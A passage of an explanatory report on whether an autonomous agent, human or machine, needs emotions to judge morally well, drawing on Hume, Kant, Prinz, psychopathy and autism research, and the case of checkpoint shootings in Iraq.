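# Whether an autonomous agent needs emotions to make good moral judgments

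## What the question asks

Moral judgment is the ability to reach verdicts that an act is right, wrong, required or permitted, and the term also refers to the verdicts themselves. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much of that ability depends on emotion. David Hume (1711–1776) thought certain emotions were necessary to moral thought. Immanuel Kant, writing some decades later, thought they distorted it, or at best followed verdicts that reason had already reached. Kauppinen (2022), in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*, points out that neither side denies the everyday influence of emotion: people easily find flaws in someone they envy, and guilt over a cruel joke makes the person who told it more careful next time. They disagree about how far this influence reaches and whether to welcome it.

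An autonomous agent is a person or machine that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without step-by-step direction. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) objects to such weapons partly because they would feel no compassion, which the organisation regards as an important check on the killing of civilians. This objection raises the more general question of whether an agent that feels no compassion, guilt or similar emotion could still judge and act well. The answer depends a good deal on what one means by an emotion, by judging well, and by needing something to do so.

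### Emotion, compassion and empathy

Researchers have no agreed definition of emotion, but they mostly agree on what a typical episode contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. She evaluates the bear as dangerous, her heart rate and blood pressure go up, she has an unpleasant feeling, and she is ready to run. Her facial expression changes, and her attention fixes on the bear.

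Theorists disagree about which of these components makes the episode an emotion. William James, the nineteenth-century American psychologist, chose the feeling of the bodily changes, while others have chosen the evaluation or the readiness to act. The choice affects whether an agent supposed to have no emotions really lacks them. A machine that classifies the bear as dangerous and backs away has something like the evaluation and the readiness to act, but no pounding heart and, presumably, no feeling. If emotions are fundamentally action tendencies, the machine has much of what fear requires, but if James was right, it has none of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether artificial systems could have emotions without being able to experience anything.

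In this report, an emotion is a state directed at something, such as fear of a dog, that usually combines an evaluation, a feeling, bodily change and a readiness to act. The readiness to act can be missing, since sadness tends to reduce it and joy at winning a race may call for no action. An agent without emotions feels no such states, though it may have some of their unfelt components. A functional substitute is something that plays an emotion's role in judgment without being felt.

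Emotions are about things, so they can be right or wrong. To fear something is to experience it as dangerous, and to be angry at something is to experience it as a slight. An emotion is fitting when its object deserves it to the degree felt, so terror of a harmless spider is not fitting. People can also keep fearing what they sincerely judge to be safe, which is some reason to think that emotions and considered judgments are different states, even though they usually occur together.

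Compassion is concern at another's suffering that moves one to relieve it. Klimecki and Singer (2015) use a similar definition, which combines concern with a desire for the other person's welfare. "Empathy" is less precise. The National Academies' *Unraveling the Neurobiology of Empathy and Compassion* (2025) describes it as the ability to understand and share the feelings of others, but a person can understand a feeling without sharing it. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels without having to feel it. Batson's *These Things Called Empathy* (2009) gives the example of a friend who is losing her job. You can tell from what she says and does that she is hurt and scared, even if you aren't scared yourself. Affective empathy is feeling something like what she feels. Klimecki (2017) reports that the brain regions that process a person's own pain partly overlap with those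 that respond to someone else's, and takes this as a sign that people understand others through similar experiences in themselves.

Affective empathy also differs from compassion. *Neuroscience and Compassion* describes affective empathy as feeling with someone, and compassion as feeling for someone and being motivated to help. A visitor who leaves the ward because a patient's pain distresses him has affective empathy but doesn't help the patient. A nurse may feel none of the pain but stay all night out of compassion. A con artist needs only cognitive empathy, which is also the kind a machine could most easily have, because its definition doesn't require feeling.

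### A guard at a checkpoint

This report will return to the case of a guard at a road checkpoint at dusk. Car bombs have hit other checkpoints that month. A car appears a hundred metres away, travelling at sixty kilometres an hour, and will reach the checkpoint in six seconds. The guard waves, shouts and fires a warning shot, but the car does not slow down. The driver may be a bomber. He may also have failed to see the checkpoint, or have bad brakes, or have mistaken the warning shot for an attack and sped up. The guard, who may be a soldier or a machine, must decide whether to fire at the car.

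Soldiers in Iraq often faced versions of this decision after the invasion of 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Civilians Fall Victim to Hair Triggers* (2003) describes Adil al-Kawwaz driving his wife and four children home through Baghdad one August night. He could not see the checkpoint in the dark and drove too close, and American soldiers killed him and three of the children. Human Rights Watch investigated and found that another car had come down the same street first, at high speed and with music blaring. The soldiers shouted and fired warning shots before shooting at that car, but they fired on the al-Kawwaz family without warning. Even when soldiers do give a warning, it may leave very little time to respond. An eyewitness in The Independent described a measured burst at a car with children in it some fifty yards away, followed perhaps less than a second later by a general volley.

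In January 2005, US soldiers near the northern Iraqi town of Tal Afar killed the two people in the front of a car that had not obeyed their hand signals. Six children were in the back. In a statement carried by DVIDS, *Iraqis Killed Attempting to Drive Through Military Patrol* (2005), the military expressed regret for the deaths and cited the prevalence of car bombs. Letting a car approach was also dangerous. That April, a suicide car bomber struck an Iraqi army checkpoint in the same town and killed four or five people, according to Iraq Body Count's *4-5 by suicide car bomb in Tal Afar*.

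The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011) found reports of 681 civilian deaths and 120 insurgent deaths in what the military calls escalation-of-force incidents, where soldiers move from signals to shooting. This ratio is not an error rate because it counts deaths rather than decisions. At Ramadi in June 2005, for example, a Marine's shots at one car killed seven people, two of them children. The ratio also leaves out every car that a guard rightly let through.

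### What counts as judging well

Suppose the car is carrying a family and the guard doesn't shoot. In one sense the guard has judged well, because the verdict was correct, but it would have been just as correct if the guard had reached it by tossing a coin. A verdict is correct, in the sense that matters for assessing the guard, if it is the right one given what the guard could have known. A good outcome isn't enough to make it correct, and a guard with only six seconds of evidence can make a reasonable decision that turns out terribly.

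A more demanding standard is reliability, the ability to reach correct verdicts in new cases. The guard might face a family tonight, an ambulance tomorrow, and next week a driver who is speeding because someone is chasing him. A guard who decides by flipping a coin does not meet this standard, and neither does one who has memorised last month's incidents but cannot handle one that differs from them. An observer could in principle measure reliability from a long enough record of decisions, without taking a view on what goes on inside the guard.

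No one could tell from the record why the guard decided as it did. One soldier might hold fire because the people in the car are probably harmless and their lives matter. Another might do so because a shooting would lead to an inquiry and he would lose his leave. Where inquiries are strict, the two may behave identically for years, but only the first reaches the verdict and acts on it for the right reasons. Kauppinen draws a related distinction between behaviour that benefits others and behaviour that comes from the agent's own thought that it is morally good or required. Worker ants, for example, sacrifice themselves for the colony, but nobody thinks they make moral judgments.

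A finding that machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers at checkpoints would be evidence of the machines' reliability, but almost none that they judged for the right reasons. Kauppinen notes that ethicists from Mencius and Aristotle onwards have held that virtuous people both do the right thing and feel the right way. That may well be true of virtue, but including the right feelings in the definition of "good judgment" would settle the question against an emotionless agent before any investigation. Judging for the right reasons should therefore mean that what makes the act right is also what moves the agent, which leaves open what part feeling plays.

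### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that emotion is necessary for moral judgment can mean several things. Passos-Ferreira's *In defense of empathy* lists constitutional, epistemological, developmental, motivational and normative ways in which people have tied morality to empathy. Some of these concern what empathy does, such as giving knowledge or moving someone to act. Who needs emotion, and when, is a separate question, and "necessary" can refer to four different claims about it, which call for different evidence.

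Emotion might be part of what a moral judgment is, as having three sides is part of what a triangle is. Some sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgments consist of or rest on emotions, make this claim. Moral rationalists, who think reason alone is enough to tell right from wrong, reject it. If the claim is true, an agent without emotions makes no moral judgments, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs emotion to learn morality. A child could learn all the household rules by rote and only later begin to feel bad about breaking them. On this view, she would start making moral judgments when those feelings began, after she had already learned the rules.

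A weaker claim is that humans need emotion to judge well because of how their brains work. Much of the evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps process emotion. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reviews studies in which these patients were more likely than other people to endorse harming one person to benefit a greater number. They also lacked the change in skin conductance, a bodily sign of emotion, that healthy people tend to show when facing such dilemmas. The review concludes that emotions cause at least some moral judgments. Perhaps they do, but the patients still make moral judgments, since "it is acceptable to harm one person to save five" is a moral judgment whether or not it is a good one.

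The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Hanno Sauer argue, partly from patients of this sort, that moral judgments consist of emotions. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, replies that the studies they rely on describe patients making what look very much like moral judgments, though unusual ones. He adds that bad behaviour proves little by itself, since a person can judge an act wrong and do it anyway. Facts about human brains also don't settle what a differently built agent would need, just as most people's need for pencil and paper to multiply two six-digit numbers doesn't show that a pocket calculator needs them.

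Another claim is that humans need emotion while growing up but not afterwards. Brain injuries early in life often have better outcomes than later ones, but damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex seems to be an exception. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, people injured there early tend to show more severe social misconduct and impaired moral judgment. One suggestion is that people injured later can draw on experience they gained while the region was intact. If so, people might need emotion to learn moral judgment but not to exercise it later, and the early cases would give no reason to think that an adult who lost her emotions would lose her grasp of right and wrong. Even the developmental claim is not firmly supported by this evidence, because early damage may also disturb the growth of other brain areas that depend on the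 region, in which case missing emotion would be only part of the explanation.

The strongest claim is that any agent needs emotion to judge well, however it was built and however it learned. Evidence from patients could not establish this, however many were studied. It would take an argument about what judging well involves and why only emotion could supply it. Even a successful argument would not show that emotion is part of the judgment itself. For example, any guard, human or machine, needs some information about an approaching car to reach a verdict, but that information is not part of the verdict.

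### Three positions

The oldest tradition of distrust toward emotion treats it as a hindrance. The Stoics, an ancient school that included the Roman writer Seneca, thought most emotions were mistaken judgments about what is important, and Seneca wanted people to destroy their anger instead of merely controlling it. Kant also distrusted emotions, but he did so because he considered them foreign to a person's true self, so that someone who acts on them is not governing himself. On this view of emotion as a hindrance, fear makes a guard at the checkpoint see a bomber in every speeding car, so a guard that feels no fear could wait another second. People who expect robots to fight more humanely than soldiers reason in a similar way.

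Others hold that emotion is indispensable. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", because he thought reason could find the means to an end but could never by itself move anyone to pursue it. On this view, a guard with perfect information and no concern for anybody would have no motive to hold fire. Human Rights Watch adds two arguments closer to the guard's situation. The first is that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians. The second is that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening enemy requires understanding the intentions behind a person's actions, which it says a robot could not do. The first argument concerns an emotion, but the second concerns cognitive empathy, and it supports the need for emotion only if recognising fear in a driver requires being able to feel it. The overlapping brain regions Klimecki describes are some evidence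 that this is true of humans, but not that it is true of machines.

On the remaining view, only the wrong emotions cause the trouble. Aristotle agreed that emotions are an important source of irrationality, but his remedy was to educate them, because he held that a virtuous person feels emotions that fit their objects. Augustine later judged emotions by the goodness of the love behind them. On this view, the problem at the checkpoint is fear out of proportion to the danger, or anger at a driver who has done nothing. A guard with no fear at all might wave the bomb through. People who accept this diagnosis can still disagree about the emotionless guard. Some may add, with Aristotle, that good emotions are part of being good, so a machine that never panics is still missing something. Others may blame bad emotions for the shootings without adding this, which leaves open whether the machine lacks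 anything it needs. Answering that question requires looking at the particular jobs that emotions do.

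## Knowing that an act is wrong

Emotion's most basic role may be to give people their grasp of what "wrong" means. A visitor to a foreign country can memorise which hand to eat with without seeing any point in the rule. A machine guard might store the rule against shooting civilians in the same way. It would then know that the act is forbidden, but it seems possible to know this without judging the act wrong. Sentimentalists think that emotion accounts for the difference.

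According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, sentimentalists make different claims about how emotions relate to moral thoughts. If you think your neighbour did something wrong, some would say that an emotion or similar attitude is fundamentally why you think so. Others would say that the thought itself is made of such attitudes, so it is more like an urge to hit a computer that isn't working than a belief about Pluto. If emotions only explain why humans have moral thoughts, another kind of agent might arrive at the same thoughts without emotions.

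### Hume's argument from motivation

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgments can move people to act by themselves.
2. Reason can never move anyone to act by itself.
3. Therefore, moral judgments do not come from reason alone.

Ordinary experience seems to support the claim that moral judgments move people. A shopper hands back extra change because keeping it would be unfair, even if nobody would find out. Hume argued that reason alone can't move people, because it only works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovers facts, especially about causes. A merchant may add up his accounts and learn what he owes, but he won't pay unless he wants to be rid of the debt or wants something else that paying will bring. Likewise, perfect information won't move the guard who has no concern for anybody, unless he wants something that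 acting will bring.

The argument from motivation shows at most that an agent needs to care about something, in a sense of "care" that may not involve feeling. Hume's "passions" include desires, and also what he called calm passions, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. A lasting desire that people not come to harm would satisfy the argument even if the agent who had it never felt anything. If a machine's choices are steered by the goal of protecting civilians, that goal plays the same role in motivating it. One could deny that such a goal is a passion, but nothing in the argument supports the denial.

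Hume makes a stronger claim elsewhere in the *Treatise*. He asks readers to examine a wilful murder and find the fact that makes it vicious. He says they will find motives, intentions and a death, but no viciousness until they look inward and find their own feeling of disapproval. If Hume is right about what people are doing when they call an act wrong, an agent with goals but no feelings could not do it.

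### Prinz's stronger claim

The philosopher Jesse Prinz develops this side of Hume in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). He holds that moral judgments consist of sentiments, which he defines as dispositions to feel certain emotions. Someone with a sentiment against stealing tends to get angry at thieves and to feel guilty if she steals. On his view, to think that stealing is wrong is to have that sentiment. She still has it when she isn't feeling angry or guilty, just as a man with a fear of flying still has that fear while he is gardening.

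Prinz gives this role to anger, disgust and guilt, but not to empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2011), he denies that empathy is part of moral judgment, a necessary cause of it, or what makes it motivating. He adds that empathy's biases can make it harmful. He also follows James in thinking that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body. On this view, an agent without a body would have no emotions and so would make no moral judgments, however good its decisions were.

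Some of Prinz's evidence comes from experiments in which emotion appears to change people's moral verdicts. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), for example, used hypnosis to make people feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word, and these people condemned acts more severely when the description contained that word. But when Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled experiments on whether unrelated disgust makes moral verdicts harsher, they found only a slight average effect, which might disappear if unpublished null results were counted. Even a large effect would show only that emotion influences moral judgments, not that moral judgments consist of emotion.

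Prinz also asks the reader to imagine someone who knows everything about killing, including how much unhappiness it causes, but has no tendency to feel bad about it. He thinks we would deny that this person believes killing is wrong. Many readers share the intuition, but others would say that the person believes it and doesn't care. Real cases are hard to use against him. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing at the news of a massacre and still say that it was wrong, but Prinz can answer that her illness is blocking a disposition to feel that she still has. Testing his theory requires people who have lacked the disposition for most of their lives.

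As Eggers presents it, Prinz's argument also has a logical gap. It moves from the claim that emotional responses are necessary and sufficient for moral judgment to the conclusion that moral judgments consist of them. But even if every animal with a heart had kidneys, and every animal with kidneys had a heart, hearts would not be made of kidneys. Similarly, even if emotion and moral judgment always occurred together, one might be the other, cause it, or regularly follow from it.

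### What rationalists deny

Kant agreed with Hume that moral judgments can move people by themselves, but unlike Hume, he thought that reason can too. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who needs money and considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's own plan would be impossible. He can work this out without consulting his feelings, and Kant thought that seeing it gives a rational person a motive not to make the promise. A feeling that Kant called respect accompanies this recognition, but he held that reason produces the feeling.

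A follower of Hume will ask why the man should care that his plan couldn't work if everyone adopted it. The man might well reply that most people keep their promises, so it works for him. Kant thought a man who said this would be reasoning badly, while Hume thought he would merely have unusual desires. Neither answer depends on whether the man feels compassion for the lender.

Joshua May, a present-day rationalist, rejects the same premise of Hume's on more empirical grounds. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), he argues that moral beliefs can create new desires. Suppose a man who loves steak reads about factory farms, concludes that eating meat is wrong, and then begins to want to give it up. Followers of Hume will say that he must already have had a general desire to do what is right, which his new belief only applied to meat. May thinks the evidence does not require us to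 assume this extra desire. It is hard to see what observation would decide between them, since both predict that the man will stop ordering steak. May also disagrees with Prinz about what produces moral beliefs. He attributes them mostly to reasoning, much of it quick and unconscious, about such things as an act's consequences and the person's intentions.

One can also resist Hume by denying that moral judgments motivate anyone by themselves, a view called externalism. Externalists think the shopper returns the money because she judges that she should and also wants to do what she should. Without that desire, she could make the same judgment and keep the money. Internalists, who agree with Hume on this point, reply that someone who is not moved at all is not really making a moral judgment, and is using "wrong" only to report what others call wrong, as an atheist might call a day holy.

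### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths can usually say which acts are wrong, and many commit those acts without remorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* borrows a phrase from the philosopher Adina Roskies and calls them apparent "walking counterexamples" to internalism, but they are counterexamples only if they understand what they are saying when they call an act wrong.

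The psychologist Elliot Turiel, who began this work in the 1970s, devised a test that seemed able to show whether someone understands that an act is wrong or only knows that it is forbidden. The experimenter describes a child who hits another child, or a child who wears pyjamas to school, and asks whether the act is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or at another school, and why. By the age of four, most children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where there is a rule against it. The checkpoint has rules of both kinds. A commander can decide whether drivers must stop at fifty metres or at a hundred, but he can't make it right to shoot a family the guard knows to be harmless. A guard who saw no difference between these rules would be missing part of what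 it means for an act to be wrong, even if he obeyed them all.

In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders, all of whom had been charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded to moral and conventional transgressions in the same way. Blair proposed that a healthy child finds another's distress unpleasant and comes to associate that feeling with the acts that cause distress, but a psychopath never forms the association. Several philosophers, including Prinz, concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts.

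The details fit this conclusion less well. The psychopaths treated breaches of convention as seriously as moral wrongs, and said that even these breaches would stay wrong if the authorities permitted them. Blair had predicted the opposite, that they would treat hitting as lightly as a breach of the dress code. He suggested that the men may have wanted to show that they had learned society's rules. Prisoners have an obvious reason to do this, and with ten men in a group, a few trying to look reformed could produce much of the difference. Groups this small would also make any estimate of the effect's size very imprecise.

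Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), tested 109 incarcerated offenders with a forced choice between the two kinds of transgression, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. The men's total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though IQ and some individual components of psychopathy helped to explain performance. This study is the main reason the early result now looks weak. In *Psychopaths and Blame* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy makes the fair objection that the forced choice helps participants answer correctly. A man who would never draw the distinction unprompted may be able to sort acts into two kinds once he is told that there are two. Levy also points out that the psychopathic traits most closely tied to emotion were associated with worse performance.

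The test has problems too. Levy notes that pinching someone is wrong because it hurts, but it is surely less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. A boxer can also give up his right not to be punched, so permission sometimes matters even where the rule is plainly moral. The marks that are supposed to identify moral judgments therefore don't always occur together. It is also unclear whether passing the test depends on emotion. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people, especially those easily disgusted, often condemned a dinner guest for spitting in his water glass even if the host allowed it. When Royzman, Leeman and Baron (2009) repeated the study and asked whether anyone was negatively affected, 71 per cent of people said yes, and these people were more likely to condemn the act regardless of permission. In a further experiment, the researchers measured proneness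 to disgust two weeks in advance, and it no longer predicted the answers. People seem to have condemned the spitting because they believed it was harmful.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), instead gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In some dilemmas a person could save several lives by harming one person at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, and in others only by harming someone with his own hands. All the groups endorsed harm at a distance more often, and the groups did not differ significantly (F(2,69) = 0.21, p = .81). A stress test had raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other men but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that the psychopaths' emotional responses were blunted. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right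 and wrong but don't care.

This conclusion is too strong for a study with 14 psychopaths. They gave higher average approval than the other groups in 8 of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would help other people, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The question was also worded "Would you" do it, which is about choice. Tassy, Deruelle, Mancini and colleagues (2013), in *High Levels of Psychopathic Traits Alters Moral Choice but Not Moral Judgment*, asked 102 students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. That fits the idea of knowing an act is wrong without caring better than the Dutch result does, although students with some psychopathic traits are very different from psychopaths.

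*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants, gives a better idea of the size of the difference. The overall correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgment was .14 (95 per cent confidence interval .06 to .22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was .16 for sacrificial dilemmas. It was .10 for tests in which people rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. The second correlation is described as significant in the abstract, but the p-value reported in the results is .11. Published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones .03, so the true overall figure may be smaller still. Larsen's reading is that the analysis can't rule out that psychopaths are just as disposed to moral judgment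 as other people. The overall confidence interval does exclude zero, but he is right that the results show nothing like a general moral blindness. The analysis left out studies that used Turiel's test, so it neither confirms nor refutes Blair's finding.

The dilemma results are also hard to interpret, because the analysis counts a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical. Someone may be willing because he cares a great deal about the several, or because he cares very little about the rule against killing. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews experiments designed to separate these motives, and links psychopathy to a weaker response to moral rules. In one experiment, American online workers said either what they found acceptable themselves or what society would find acceptable. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both answers, so people with these traits may differ from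 others partly in what they know about social standards and partly in whether they share them.

There may also be more specific gaps. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) found that psychopathic traits were more closely related to judgments about frightening people than to judgments about injuring them. How people expected frightening remarks to make them feel partly explained this, though the statistical support was weak. If the finding holds up, someone who rarely feels fear may underrate how bad it is to cause it, while still knowing that physical injury is bad. *Disparities in the Moral Intuitions of Criminal Offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) found that among 222 offenders, those with more psychopathic traits gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. This could be because they cared less about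 harm, so it doesn't show that they failed to understand why harming people is wrong.

### Autism and respect for reasons

Autism entered the debate because philosophers believed that autistic people, like psychopaths, lacked empathy. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argued that if moral concern came from empathy, autistic people would be as indifferent to morality as psychopaths are, yet many are very conscientious. She drew on accounts by autistic adults who find other people's feelings hard to read and who work hard to figure out how to treat them fairly. She concluded that psychopaths' moral failing can't be a lack of empathy. She argued that they lack respect for reasons, which is a concern to find the reasons for and against an act and be guided by them, and she took this as support for Kant.

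Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008). She agreed that autistic people can be moral agents without much empathy, but doubted that reason was what moved them. In her view, human moral concern grows from several emotional sources, including attachment to other people, concern about one's place in a social group, and the need to find order and meaning in the world. Autistic people may draw more heavily on the need for order. The distress that some of them feel when a rule is broken suggests that their concern for consistency involves a lot of emotion, in which case their moral agency supports Hume's view.

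A defender of Kennett can answer that respect for reasons is more than a liking for order. Suppose a teacher always lets the oldest child choose first. Someone who only likes order may never want to change this, but someone who respects reasons will when a younger child points out that she never gets a turn. McGeer could accept this and still say that in humans the willingness to listen depends on an emotion. But that would show only how humans come to care about reasons. A differently built agent might revise its plans in response to the child's complaint without feeling anything.

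Both sides, however, wrongly assumed that autism involves a general lack of empathy. Dziobek and colleagues (2008) tested adults with Asperger syndrome, which clinicians now diagnose as autism. These adults had more trouble than other adults working out what people in photographs were feeling, but reported as much concern for them. Shalev and colleagues (2022) found that high affective empathy relative to cognitive empathy predicted autism. Even the difficulty with cognitive empathy may be partly mutual, since non-autistic people also misread autistic people. The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, called this the "double empathy problem" in 2012.

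Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying one's own emotions, explains much of the old impression that autistic people lack empathy. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) estimated that about 50 per cent of autistic people have it, compared with about 5 per cent of people in comparison groups. Bird and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received painful shocks. The insula, a brain region involved in feeling pain and empathizing with others' pain, responded less in people with more alexithymia, and autism itself made no further difference. An autistic person without alexithymia may therefore feel another's pain as strongly as a non-autistic person does.

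Alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and expressing emotions, also appears to affect moral judgments. *How Psychopathy Connects Alexithymia to Decisions That Sacrifice Others* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people with this difficulty were more willing to endorse harm for the greater good, especially if they also had psychopathic traits. Brewer and colleagues (2015) asked autistic and non-autistic people with similar levels of alexithymia whether it was acceptable to make remarks that would upset, frighten or anger someone. Alexithymia predicted the judgments of the non-autistic people but not those of the autistic people, who seemed to base their answers on something other than emotional information. Autism itself did not predict different judgments.

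This is better evidence for Kennett's view than the examples she used. It suggests that people can make ordinary judgments about hurting others while relying less on their own emotions. But the autistic participants did have emotions, and may have needed them to learn why it is bad to frighten someone. Kennett's original argument holds only for cognitive empathy. Autistic people who have trouble reading others can still care very much about treating them well.

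### Why neither group is emotionless

Like autistic people, psychopaths do have emotions. They can be angry, excited or frustrated, even if they feel little guilt. It isn't clear how much less emotionally responsive they are overall. *Comparing the Relationship between Emotional Responsiveness and Psychopathy across Assessment Types* pools eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and reports a correlation of −.01 between total psychopathy scores and emotional responsiveness. This is hard to reconcile with the flat cortisol levels in the Dutch study, probably because "psychopath" covers people with quite different emotional lives. Prinz can therefore say that psychopaths who make normal moral judgments do so with the emotions they have. A psychopath who is furious when someone steals his wallet has at least part of what Prinz calls a sentiment against stealing.

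When psychopaths do judge badly, missing emotion may not be the cause, because the Psychopathy Checklist also counts impulsiveness and a criminal history. *Executive Functions in Psychopathy*, another meta-analysis, links psychopathy to small deficits in planning and self-restraint, and attributes these deficits to the impulsive and antisocial traits of psychopathy rather than the emotional ones. Of the 14 psychopaths in the Dutch study, nearly two thirds had a diagnosis of substance abuse, and the seven with IQ scores on file averaged about 82. Psychopaths and patients who acquired brain injuries in adulthood also grew up among people with ordinary emotions and learned the word "wrong" from them.

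The evidence counts against the idea that a person needs a normal amount of guilt or compassion to tell which acts are wrong, but it can't establish what an agent with no emotions would understand. Suppose a machine guarding a checkpoint refuses an order to fire on a car that it knows contains a family. It says it refused because the family would die, and it would refuse the same order from any commander at any other checkpoint. Its answers would pass Turiel's test. May could accept that the machine judges the shooting to be wrong, provided that the reason it gives actually guides it. Prinz would have to say that it makes no moral judgment, however many such orders it refused.

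## Noticing what matters and seeing when a rule does not fit

The machine that refused to fire on the family could do so only because it had the information that a family was in the car. A real guard would see many things at once, such as the car's speed, a cracked headlight, bedding piled on the roof and a small face between the front seats, and would have to pick out the ones that showed a family was inside. Nobody has time to reason about every detail, so something has to select a few first. Some philosophers think that emotion does this in humans.

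Ronald de Sousa made an influential version of this claim in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). A person could draw endless conclusions from what she already knows, most of them useless at any given moment, and she would never finish checking each one for relevance. De Sousa suggested that emotions solve this problem by making a few things stand out and keeping the rest out of mind, as fear does when it fixes the hiker's attention on the bear. Concern for someone may work the same way, as when a father at a noisy party hears his own child crying upstairs and none of the other guests do.

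Philosophers of AI call a similar difficulty the frame problem. Part of it is working out which features of a situation bear on a rule. In a military example that Lin and colleagues gave in 2008, a robot with a rule against letting human beings come to harm sees a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier. If the robot notices only the knife and the wounded soldier, it may attack the medic. Its designers could add a rule about medics, but that wouldn't help when a farmer uses a kitchen knife to cut a burning coat off someone.

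The example is good evidence that a list of rules isn't enough, but much weaker evidence that the robot needs emotion. The robot fails to work out what the medic is trying to do, which is a failure of cognitive empathy. An enemy who wanted the wounded man dead could understand what the medic was doing and might shoot the medic for that reason.

### Practical wisdom on the battlefield

Aristotle called the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He thought that general rules could never supply it on their own, because circumstances vary too much. Some critics of autonomous weapons have applied his account to war. In the case of a soldier at the checkpoint, their argument goes roughly as follows:

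1. The soldier knows a general rule, that one must never intentionally harm noncombatants.
2. His upbringing and training have also given him a settled desire for what is good, so he wants the people whom the rule protects to be safe.
3. Desires are for particular things, so this one turns his attention to the man in the car. He thinks, "I don't want to harm this person", and looks for signs that the driver is lost or dazzled by the low sun.
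4. He decides what to do here and now, which may be to wait another second.

The critics rely mostly on the second step. Soldiers face damaged buildings, weapons that jam and enemies who freely choose how to respond, so they can never know enough to calculate the right act. A well-trained desire is supposed to make up for the missing knowledge by directing the soldier to what matters most. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who adapted much of Aristotle's ethics, described a military kind of prudence. The critics conclude that machines, which have no such desire, can never have practical wisdom and so can't be trusted to replace soldiers.

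Desire only partly makes up for missing knowledge. Wanting to spare the driver may help the guard decide where to look, but it won't reveal whether there is a bomb in the boot or help him see through a windscreen that is too dirty.

This desire, like the one in Hume's argument, may not have to be felt. Aquinas distinguished the will from the passions, which he thought required a body, and he held that angels have wills but no passions. He would have denied that a machine could have a will, but that is a different objection from its lack of emotions. Aristotle gives the critics more support, because he thought practical wisdom required a good character, including the right emotions. But he was describing how human beings become wise, which leaves open what a machine would need.

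People can also train their attention not to depend on what they feel. At a crash with many casualties, pity draws a bystander to whoever is screaming. Paramedics learn to check quiet casualties early, because anyone who is screaming is breathing. A paramedic may have chosen her job out of compassion, but the habit still works at the end of a long shift, when she is too tired to feel much. Designers could give a machine a similar habit by penalising it far more heavily during training for missing a child than for missing a spare tyre.

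A defender of emotion can answer that the designers have to know in advance what to penalise. They will think of children and ambulances, but not of everything that might matter. A person who cares about others can notice something nobody told her to look for, such as an old man's embarrassment at being searched in front of his grandchildren. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the breadth of human concern, and it isn't obvious that concern has to be felt to be that broad. Testing can show how far a machine's training carries over to unforeseen cases, and language models' moral verdicts are one thing to test.

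### Mercy and wrongful orders

A guard who notices everything may still have to depart from a rule or disobey an order. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that emotion prompts soldiers to do this. They focus mainly on mercy, which is compassion towards someone one has the power to harm. A soldier who has absorbed a cruel ideology may still be unable to shoot the prisoner in front of him. The critics say that a machine without emotions would have no basis for departing from its programming.

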